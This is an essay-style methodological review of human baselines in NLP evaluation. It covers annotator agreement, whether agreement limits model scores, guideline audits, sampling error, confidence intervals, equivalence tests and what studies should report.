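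For the arXiv task, each annotator sorted 30 academic papers into groups of their own choosing. The adjusted Rand index measures how similar two groupings are, where 1 means identical and 0 means as similar as expected by chance. The annotators' groupings scored −0.001, so knowing that one annotator had put two papers together didn't help predict whether the other had. A paper on learning from sound and video could reasonably go under audio, vision or machine learning.

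The human score of 49.2 on this task is also hard to interpret because it is a V-measure, which doesn't correct for chance. A V-measure is higher when each group contains papers from only one category and each category's papers are all in one group. If the 30 papers came from ten categories of three, someone who put every paper in its own group would score 81.

### Whether models win by reproducing noise

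El Assadi and colleagues observe that models outperform people by the widest margin on tasks where people agree with each other least. They conclude that on these tasks, models are reproducing arbitrary patterns in the labels rather than understanding the texts better than people do. This may be right for some datasets, but the observation is weak evidence for it. When people find a task difficult, they tend to disagree with each other and score poorly, which leaves more room for a model to beat them. The same pattern would appear if the answer key were perfect and the model were better at the task.

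"Noise" is also a misleading word here, because the claim requires errors that follow a pattern a model could learn. Suppose a fifth of the labels on a yes-or-no task are wrong at random. A perfect annotator would score 80% on average, and no model could do better, because nothing in the text predicts which labels are wrong. But if the wrong labels are the ones on every sarcastic post, a model can learn to misread sarcasm and score 100%.

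The Russian similarity task seems to have this pattern. Its answer key rates some pairs of news texts as identical in meaning even though one text contains much more information. The annotator rated these pairs as only partly similar. The best model scored 69.5 and the annotator scored 58.7, but the model's lead could be explained by its agreement with a doubtful rule in the key.

Other datasets fit the claim less well. The arXiv key comes from the site's subject categories, so a model that recovers them has learned something about how the site files papers. In the Russian sentiment task, many texts are neutral press releases that the key still marks as positive or negative. The annotator scored 92.5% on this task and the best model 81.2%, although models should have done well if ambiguity favoured them.

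Comparing models with and without labelled examples is one way to test the claim. An embedding doesn't name an emotion, so MTEB's procedure trains a simple classifier on labelled examples from the same dataset, whereas HUME's annotators didn't have the key. El Assadi and colleagues also tested nine language models that received only the human instructions. The best averaged 76.1%, and people averaged 81.2% on the same tasks. This fits the idea that learning a dataset's labels helps models outscore people, but these were different models from the ones that produced the embeddings. A more informative test would give one model the emotion task with no examples and then with several hundred.

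Another test is to rescore people and models on only the items where people were unanimous. Declerck and colleagues report that when Nangia and Bowman did this for GLUE, people's advantage over models grew by more than 3 points on average. That increase is partly automatic, since removing the items that divided people removes most of their mistakes. On some tasks, the models scored lower on the unanimous items than on the full test, which is more revealing. Clear items should be easier for a model that understands the text, so these models had probably learned quirks of the labels.

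The most direct test would be to have a larger, more varied group compare labels, without knowing their source, for the emotion posts on which the best model matched the key and neither annotator did. If the group preferred the annotators' labels, the key would be the likely reason for the model's lead.

El Assadi and colleagues recommend improving or dropping tasks with a kappa below 0.4. The emotion task falls just below this threshold, but its kappa comes from only about 48 posts, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.6. Benchmark maintainers should collect more labels before deleting a dataset on this basis.

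### Agreement and model scores in ethnographic texts

If disagreement reflects difficult or unclear items, models should make more errors on the items people disagree about. *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. Two experts read each description and recorded which of six kinds of synchronised behaviour it mentioned, such as singing or marching in unison. They then resolved their disagreements through discussion, and the agreed answers became the answer key for seven language models.

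Agreement between the experts, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.92 for singing to 0.25 for general movement. Model F1 tended to be higher for features on which the experts agreed more, with a correlation of 0.61 between kappa and F1. Goodall and colleagues take this as a sign that human agreement sets an approximate ceiling on model performance.

A correlation over six features is very uncertain. If the features are treated as independent observations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.95. Rarity could also produce the correlation, since a feature that appears in few rituals will have a lower kappa and a lower F1 even if mistakes are equally common. Goodall and colleagues analysed how common each feature was, but only in a larger dataset of 115 other features. A single expert had labelled nearly all of those, so there was no agreement between annotators to compare.

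Some models also scored above the supposed ceiling, with an F1 slightly higher than the experts' kappa for marching and general movement. The comparison isn't quite fair, because F1 is often a little higher than kappa for the same labels. In the example of 1,000 documents, the person had an F1 of 0.72 and a kappa of 0.69. But the best model also scored well below the ceiling on singing, the easiest feature, with an F1 of 0.75 against a kappa of 0.92. Agreement was therefore a poor guide to how well the best model would do.

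The study also reports that people missed 51% of features that were present but wrongly marked only 4% of those that were absent, and describes this as caution. If these rates come from scoring the two experts against each other, the gap could arise because the features are rare. Suppose two equally cautious experts each mark a feature as present in 15 of 100 rituals and agree on 8. Each then "misses" 7 of the other's 15 (47%) and "wrongly" marks 7 of the remaining 85 (8%).

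### Low agreement on translation errors

Almaghout and colleagues had two rounds of professional annotators mark the faulty passages in translations between 70 pairs of languages and give each error a category and severity. With one round as the answer key for the other, F1 averaged 0.36, even though passages counted as matching if they shared a single character, whatever their categories. When the category also had to match, F1 between people was highest for mistranslations, at 0.29, and was 0.10 for grammar. Agreement was higher on a public dataset with two language pairs, where F1 for overlapping passages reached 0.51.

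An F1 of 0.36 between annotators could mean that they missed most errors or that they marked too many. If each annotator independently finds 36% of the real errors and marks nothing else, their F1 against each other will be 0.36. It will also be 0.36 if both find every real error and each adds nearly two false alarms per real error, with no false alarms in common. To find out which happened, researchers could have a third person judge whether each marked passage contains an error.

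Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall quality scores, calculated from the errors marked, agreed with people's scores significantly better than people's scores agreed with each other in 25 of the 70 language pairs, and significantly worse in 7. Neither language was English in 20 of those 25 pairs, where human agreement was especially low. Almaghout and colleagues sensibly warn against concluding that the model could replace people for these pairs.

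High agreement among annotators doesn't guarantee good model performance either. In a separate dataset of translations from English into Egyptian Arabic, about 60% were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. The instructions required a score of zero for the wrong variety. People followed this rule, and their agreement was above 0.90, but the models gave these translations high scores. Since the rule was explicit and the task was easy for people, the high scores were model errors.

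### Is agreement a ceiling on model scores?

Researchers have often treated annotator agreement as the highest score a model could reach. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) makes this its main hypothesis. Classifiers came close to human agreement on three datasets and stayed below it on three others. *Rule Writing or Annotation* applies a similar idea to marking noun phrases. Seven annotators had F1 scores of 83.9 to 92.9 against an expert key, and the paper treats each score as an effective upper bound for a system trained on that person's labels.

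A model that sees enough examples can average out annotators' random slips, as in the argument about predicting the consensus in Natural Questions, so inconsistent labels don't necessarily prevent it from learning a distinction. But it will still inherit mistakes that its annotators make consistently. Annotator error is therefore a more plausible limit on the model when it comes from shared misunderstandings than when it comes from lapses of attention.

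A short calculation shows why agreement can't be a general ceiling. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of annotators who would give each possible answer to an item. Two annotators chosen at random agree with probability:

p₁² + p₂² + … ≤ the largest p

The inequality holds because each p² is at most p times the largest p, and the shares p add up to 1. A model that always gives the most popular answer matches a random annotator with probability equal to the largest p, so it agrees with people at least as often as they agree with each other. If 60% of people call a post sad and 40% call it angry, two people agree 52% of the time, but a model that answers "sad" agrees with a person 60% of the time.

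The limit rises further with a more accurate answer key. In the earlier example of five annotators who are each right 80% of the time, any two of them agree on 68% of items. A perfect model would score 80% against one annotator, 94.2% against the majority vote of all five and 100% against the correct answers.

*SemClinBr*, which describes a collection of Portuguese clinical notes, quotes an earlier paper by Roberts and colleagues saying that agreement between annotators shows how hard a task is and isn't an upper bound on system performance. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) also warns that agreement doesn't by itself set an upper bound for a classifier. Low agreement can reveal unclear guidelines and systematic differences between annotators, but lapses of concentration can also cause it.

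A model can also disagree with human annotators without being less accurate. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026) found that models agreed only moderately with skilled people when marking passages of text, but made errors at about the same rate as skilled crowdworkers. Much of the disagreement may therefore reflect choices that are different but no worse.

Researchers can still calculate a ceiling, the best possible score for predicting a particular set of labels. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) splits each item's annotators into two groups, using one to estimate the ceiling and the other to test models. If a model clearly beats the ceiling, the paper's fixed rule is to suspect a bad estimate, leaked test labels or mismatched procedures, and never to declare the model superhuman. This rule is sensible when human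 labels are the only answer key, because such a test can't show that a model understands emotions better than people do.

To show that a model is better than people, researchers need evidence about which answers are correct. They can then use the square-root limit from Xu and colleagues, because a model whose true accuracy exceeds it must be better than the average annotator. The limit is loose for small groups because the formula also counts each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. If pairs of annotators agree on 81% of items on average, the limit is 95% for a group of two and 90% for a very large group.

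### Auditing the written rules

Tai and Li developed a procedure for finding out why a model's labels differ from the key. Researchers could apply most of it to human labels too. It has five steps:

1. Have the model label a development sample, then calculate precision, recall and F1 for each category.
2. Select the category with the lowest F1 and the one with the largest gap between precision and recall, provided that a 95% confidence interval shows the difference is real.
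3. Find out which other categories the model confuses with these.
4. Read five to ten documents for each common confusion and decide what caused it.
5. Rewrite only the rules that are at fault, and test the new version on different documents.

The fourth step has four possible outcomes:

| What the documents show | Cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A clear rule supports the key | The model | Improve the model or its prompt |
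| A clear rule supports the model, or similar documents have different labels | The answer key | Re-examine the labels |
| The rules are vague, incomplete or contradictory | The written rules | Clarify them |
| The rules never settled the question | An undecided question of substance | Ask subject experts to decide |

Tai and Li tried this on news reports of political violence in Pakistan, which Llama 3.3 sorted into 12 categories. "Other" had the lowest F1, at 0.40. One rule described it mainly as whatever didn't fit elsewhere, and another counted any body with bullet wounds as an assassination, even if nothing suggested that the killer had targeted the victim. After Tai and Li rewrote both rules, the F1 for "other" on new reports rose from 0.43 to 0.54. Average F1 over all categories barely changed.

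The gap between precision and recall was largest for government attacks on civilians, where precision was 0.85 and recall was 0.46. Tai and Li blame the answer key. They list six similar reports of security forces destroying the hideouts or houses of suspected militants. The key labelled three as attacks on civilians and three as attacks on combatants, while the model labelled all six as attacks on combatants.

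But these labels may be consistent. The three reports labelled as attacks on civilians all describe police or other security forces destroying property, with no mention of aircraft. The other three describe attacks by helicopters or jets. The original coders may have followed an unwritten rule that treated demolition differently from an air strike. An earlier model trained on the dataset's labels had a recall of 0.70 and even higher precision for this category, so the labels seem to follow a pattern that a model can learn. Whether demolishing a suspected militant's house is an attack on a civilian is arguably an open substantive question, which the original coders could help answer.

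Tai and Li's other example shows how much unwritten rules can matter. Researchers had sorted politicians' statements about European summits by whether they claimed credit, shared it, blamed others or described events. After several rounds of training and revision, the coders' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.78, but independent coders using the published rules reached only about 0.43. The original team had probably developed shared habits that the published rules left out, although differences in skill or effort could also have contributed. A human baseline from the independent coders would make the task look much harder than it was for the trained team.

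The audit found one contradiction in these rules. Statements that Europe "must" or "should" act counted as descriptive, but another passage allowed politicians to claim credit for future actions. Clarifying this raised Llama's average F1 on new statements from 0.65 to 0.68. A further change, based on errors by the model Gemma, improved Gemma's results on shared credit but made Llama's worse. Some apparent faults in the rules may therefore be errors specific to one model.

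Higher F1 shows only that a model can reproduce the key more easily with the new wording. Tai and Li say a stronger test would be to have people apply both versions of the rules. If agreement among new coders rose from about 0.43 towards 0.78 with the revised rules, missing or contradictory instructions would be the likely cause of the original gap. If agreement stayed low, the first team probably learned something in training that the rules still leave out.

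## How many people and items a baseline needs, and what to report

A human score would vary with the people and items chosen, and this variation is called sampling error. Adding items can't remove the part that comes from testing only a few people, so a study with thousands of answers from a few people can leave the human score very uncertain.

### Errors from people and errors from items

If P people answer the same I items and researchers average their scores, the variance of that average is approximately:

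variance = between-person variance / P + between-item variance / I + remainder / (P × I)

Between-person variance reflects differences in skill, and between-item variance reflects differences in difficulty. The remaining variance has other sources, such as a lapse of attention or one person's knowledge of one topic. The standard error of the average is the square root of the total.

Suppose people's skill has a standard deviation of 8 points. With four people, the first term alone gives a standard error of 8/√4, or 4 points, however many items they answer. Reducing that standard error to 2 points takes 16 people.

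To see the effect of the other terms, suppose that on average 80% of people get an item right, and that this share varies between items with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The remainder then has a standard deviation of about 30 points.

| Design | Answers collected | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 people, the same 100 items | 400 | 5.0 points |
| 4 people, the same 1,000 items | 4,000 | 4.1 points |
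| 20 people, the same 100 items | 2,000 | 3.1 points |
| 20 people, 20 different items each | 400 | 2.7 points |

Collecting ten times as many answers from the same four people barely helps. The last design does best because it spreads 400 answers over more people and more items. It doesn't allow a majority vote or a measure of agreement, though, so a few items that everyone answers are worth adding.

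Treating the 400 answers in the first design as independent would give a standard error of 2.0 points, well under half the true value. Researchers make this mistake whenever they pool everyone's answers and apply a formula that assumes the answers are independent.

The between-person term matters only if the claim extends beyond the people tested, for example from "the model beat these four radiologists" to "the model beats radiologists."

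### Intervals for accuracy and recall

For a single person or a single majority vote, the Wilson interval shows how far the score might move with other items. If p is the share correct, n is the number of items and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 90 correct answers out of 100, this is (0.919 ± 0.062) / 1.038, or 82.6% to 94.5%.

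The more familiar formula, p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 84.1% to 95.9%. That is close enough here, but the formula is unreliable for small tests with high scores. Someone with a true accuracy of 95% has a 36% chance of answering all the items on a 20-item test correctly, and the formula then gives an interval of 100% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items and discusses the Wilson interval as an alternative.

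El Assadi and colleagues used Wilson intervals for HUME's small classification tasks and the range of the annotators' scores for its grouping and ranking tasks. With two annotators, that range has only a 50% chance of containing the median person's score.

Recall is less certain than accuracy because it depends only on the positive items. Suppose 12 of 100 documents are relevant, and a person finds 9 of them and raises 2 false alarms:

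| | Count | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95 of 100 | 95% | 89% to 98% |
| Precision | 9 of 11 | 82% | 52% to 95% |
| Recall | 9 of 12 | 75% | 47% to 91% |

A model with a recall of 90% would be 15 points ahead of this person but still inside the person's interval. To measure a recall of 75% to within 10 points either way, researchers need about 72 relevant documents, so at this prevalence they must label 600 documents. In ReaLMistake, the lowest human recall came from finding 18 of about 22 errors, so its interval runs from 61% to 93%.

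### Comparing people and a model on shared items

Comparing two separate intervals wastes information if a person and a model answered the same items, because they tend to find the same ones easy. Suppose each answers the same 200 items:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 156 | 4 |
| Person wrong | 16 | 24 |

The person scores 80% and the model 86% on the same 200 items. If they had answered separate sets of 200, the 95% interval for the model's lead would run from −1 to 13 points. Because they shared items, the lead depends only on the 20 items that one got right and the other got wrong, and the interval narrows to between 2 and 10 points. The model was right on 16 of those 20 and the person on 4. McNemar's test compares this split with 20 fair coin flips, which would be at least that uneven only 1.2% of the time.

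This calculation still treats the person as fixed. To allow for other people too, researchers can resample people and items together:

1. Draw a new group of the same size from the people tested, allowing repeats.
2. Draw a new set of items in the same way.
3. Calculate the human score, the model's score and the difference between them on this new sample.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

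If items come in groups, drawing whole groups is better, as Peng and colleagues did with questions about the same situation in HEART-Bench. Resampling also works badly with very few people. The between-person part of the standard error comes out about 13% too small with four people and 29% too small with two.

Drawing people separately for each item doesn't account for the fact that a strict annotator is strict on every item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect using 350 conversations that the same 123 people had all rated for safety. They simulated one system that matched the raters and another that had 30% of its responses altered at random. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.045 when they drew the same raters for every item and 0.019 when they drew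 raters separately. On a set of social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20, keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed to detect the difference from 500 to 2,500.

*AltRA-Test* also draws annotations separately for each item, because it is designed for datasets that don't record who gave which label. It may therefore understate the uncertainty when a few people labelled everything, but in simulations its pass rates were the same whether or not all annotators had labelled every item.

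Before collecting data, researchers can estimate how many items they need. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) based its simulations on an earlier study in which people scored 80.6%, AI scored 87.7% and the two together scored 89.3%. The simulations suggested that 250 items would give a 90% chance of detecting the gap between people and AI, and that 1,500 would give the same chance for the gap between AI and the combination. These numbers may be too low, because a standard calculation for separate samples gives about 550 items per condition for the first gap and 8,300 for the second. Testing both conditions on the same items would reduce the numbers from the standard calculation by an amount that depends on how often both get the same items wrong.

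### When a model matches people

A test that finds no significant difference between a model and people doesn't show that they are equally good, because with few enough items no test would find a difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about compressed models that developers call "near-lossless", and commits in advance not to treat a failure to find a difference as proof of equivalence.

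To show that a model matches people, researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the model is worse by more than the margin and the other to rule out that it is better by more than the margin. At the usual 5% level, the model passes both if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. With a margin of 3 points, the possible results include:

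| 90% interval for the model's lead | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −8 to +6 points | No detectable difference, but no evidence of a match |
| −2 to +2 points | The model matches people |
| +1 to +2.8 points | The model is slightly better and still matches people within the margin |
| +4 to +9 points | The model is better by more than the margin |

*NOLLI* (2026) found the third result when it compared models' scores on English and Korean puzzles. McNemar tests found a difference for four models, but none of these differences was larger than 4.8 points, and all four models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. A margin that wide would be hard to defend for many human baselines, because with a large enough test, a model scoring 70% would count as matching people scoring 79%.

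Researchers should choose the margin before seeing the results and keep to it. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) set a margin of 5 points in advance. One of its systems was equivalent to Claude Opus 4.6 only with a margin of 7 points, so the paper rightly describes the result as near-parity rather than a match.

The smaller the margin within which a study tests for equivalence, the more items it needs. Suppose a model and a human majority vote are equally accurate, and on 10% of items one is right and the other wrong. To have an 80% chance of showing equivalence, a study needs about 340 items for a margin of 5 percentage points and about 2,100 for a margin of 2. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) could test for equivalence within 2 points on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, but not on an official test of 77 questions,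 where each question is worth 1.3 points.

If the claim is about people in general, the number of people is the main constraint. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, researchers would need at least 22 people for a margin of 5 points and nearly 140 for a margin of 2, even with unlimited items. Very few human baselines are that large, so most can't support a claim that a model matches the average person to within a couple of points.

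An employer may only need to know that the model isn't much worse than people. That takes just the first of the two tests, known as a non-inferiority test. *AltRA-Test* uses one, and found that models that passed with 300 items often passed with about 100 too.

### What an average of two people can hide

*LLM-as-a-Discriminator* (Slokom, Slokom and Kante, 2026) asked two people to judge whether 20-row tables of census data were real or computer-generated. Each made 120 judgments. A person's score was the lower of their accuracy on real tables and their accuracy on computer-generated ones. The pooled human score was 66.4%, but the two people's scores differed by 20.6 points on average, and the better one scored 77.9%.

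The average also hides changes in opposite directions. For one type of synthetic table, the annotators saw ten tables without statistics about the full dataset, then the same ten with them. The first annotator's score fell from 50% to 33%, while the second's rose from 60% to 100%. The statistics seem to have helped only the second annotator, but the average rose by about 12 points, which alone would suggest that they help people.

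Scores from such small sessions also tend to be too low, because each score is the lower of two noisy figures. With five tables of each kind, someone who correctly identifies 80% of both kinds would score only 70% on average, and someone who guessed would score 38% rather than 50%. The first annotator's 50% and 33% are therefore about what guessing would produce.

Two people are too few to estimate how much scores vary across a population. If their scores are 20 points apart, the standard 95% interval for the population average extends 127 points either side of their mean, which is wider than the whole scale. Slokom and colleagues describe the human part of their study as a pilot, and readers should treat it as one.

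Each session was supposed to contain five real and five synthetic tables, so the published scores for each kind should be multiples of 20%. The first annotator's scores of 50% and 33% are impossible with that split, so that session probably had a different one. Reporting the number of correct answers for each kind of table would show which split was used.

### What a report should contain

A reader should be able to recalculate the comparison and see whom it describes. That requires the following:

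| Detail | What to report | What readers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | Number of people, their expertise, languages and relevant background | Whom the score describes |
| Recruitment | Source, screening rules, and how many people applied, passed and were later excluded | How selective the sample is |
| Pay | Hourly rate, bonuses and expected pace | Whether people had reason to be careful |
| Instructions | Full guidelines, practice items and permitted tools | Whether people and the model had the same task |
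| Items | Number, selection method and a code for each item | Whether both sides answered the same items |
| Aggregation rule | Average, majority vote or best person, and how ties were broken | Whether the score describes a person or a group |
| Individual answers | Each person's answer to each item, with the key and the model's answer | Any other score, and the paired comparison |
| Error counts | True and false positives and negatives for each person and the model | Precision, recall and their uncertainty |
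| Intervals | The method, and whether it covers people, items or both | How much the result might change with a new sample |

Most of this follows Tedeschi and colleagues, who argue in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that researchers should document human baselines as carefully as they document AI systems. They also suggest asking annotators to explain their answers, which encourages care and helps identify ambiguous items, though each answer would take longer and cost more.

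Individual answers are the most valuable thing to report, because readers can use them to calculate most of the rest. A table of them needs only five columns: a code for the person, a code for the item, the person's answer, the model's answer and the correct answer. Researchers who keep their test questions secret can still publish this table, since it identifies the questions only by code.

Each item needs the same code in every file. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested models on 5,000 problems under different conditions and kept the result for each problem, but didn't link the results across conditions. Its equivalence test therefore had to use three averages per condition instead of 5,000 pairs, and the paper calls the resulting claim only suggestive.

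*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks AI developers who publish no human baseline to explain why one wasn't appropriate or feasible and to provide another point of comparison.

### What papers report now

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, checked 284 language-processing papers from 2024 and 2025 for 20 details that other researchers would need to repeat the work. The papers all used people to rate long texts written by models, so the audit covers human evaluation and not human baselines. But many of the details are the same:

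| Detail | Share of papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Number of items | 85% |
| Number of annotators | 77% |
| Guidelines | 52% |
| Agreement between annotators | 46% |
| Recruitment platform | 35% |
| Pay | 29% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 10% |
| Use of a power analysis to choose the sample size | 0% |

The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details, and only five papers reported more than 13. Mei and colleagues gave credit for any mention of a detail, however brief, so the real gaps are probably larger. Among papers that gave these numbers, the medians were three annotators and 170 items.

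A larger audit had similar results for preparation. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers gave information about training for only 18.7% of tasks, and guidelines for 34.1%. Papers that used annotators to evaluate models reported less than papers that used them to build datasets. The audit included too few human baselines to chart separately, so it doesn't show whether their reporting is better or worse.

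The audit also contains a human baseline, in which the reference labels determine whether Gemini's percentage agreement is above or below that of people. People matched each other 79.2% of the time. Gemini matched the final, agreed labels 79.9% of the time, but when Kunilovskaya and colleagues compared it with individual people's labels, it matched 74.8% of the time. Chance-corrected agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was still slightly higher for the model, at 0.602 against 0.585.

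### Cost and privacy

Expert baselines are expensive. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that labelling 41 papers by hand cost about €6,300 in staff time, or roughly €150 per paper. At that rate, labelling all 1,603 papers in the full audit would have cost about €246,000, compared with €8,300 for the model.

Spending a limited budget on more people usually reduces the error more than spending it on more answers from the same people. Suppose experts cost €60 an hour, need two hours of training and take three minutes per item. In the earlier example, having four people label the same 100 items would cost €1,680 and give a standard error of 5.0 points. Extending the test to 1,000 items would raise the cost to €12,480 and lower the error only to 4.1 points. Having twenty people label 20 different items each would cost €3,600 and give an error of 2.7 points. This design requires an answer key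 for 400 items instead of 100, which could be costly if experts also write the key.

Some specialties may not have 20 willing experts. A baseline from four is still useful if the researchers publish all four scores and limit their claim to those four people.

Detailed reporting can also put annotators' privacy at risk. In a group of four, a job title and a nationality may be enough to identify someone, and the individual answers would then show that person's mistakes or views on sensitive subjects. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that reporting standards shouldn't pressure researchers to collect personal data they don't need. Other researchers can recalculate a score without personal data, because a random code for each person is enough to resample people and items together. Researchers can publish background information as totals for the whole group, and ask for annotators' consent before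 releasing anything more specific.
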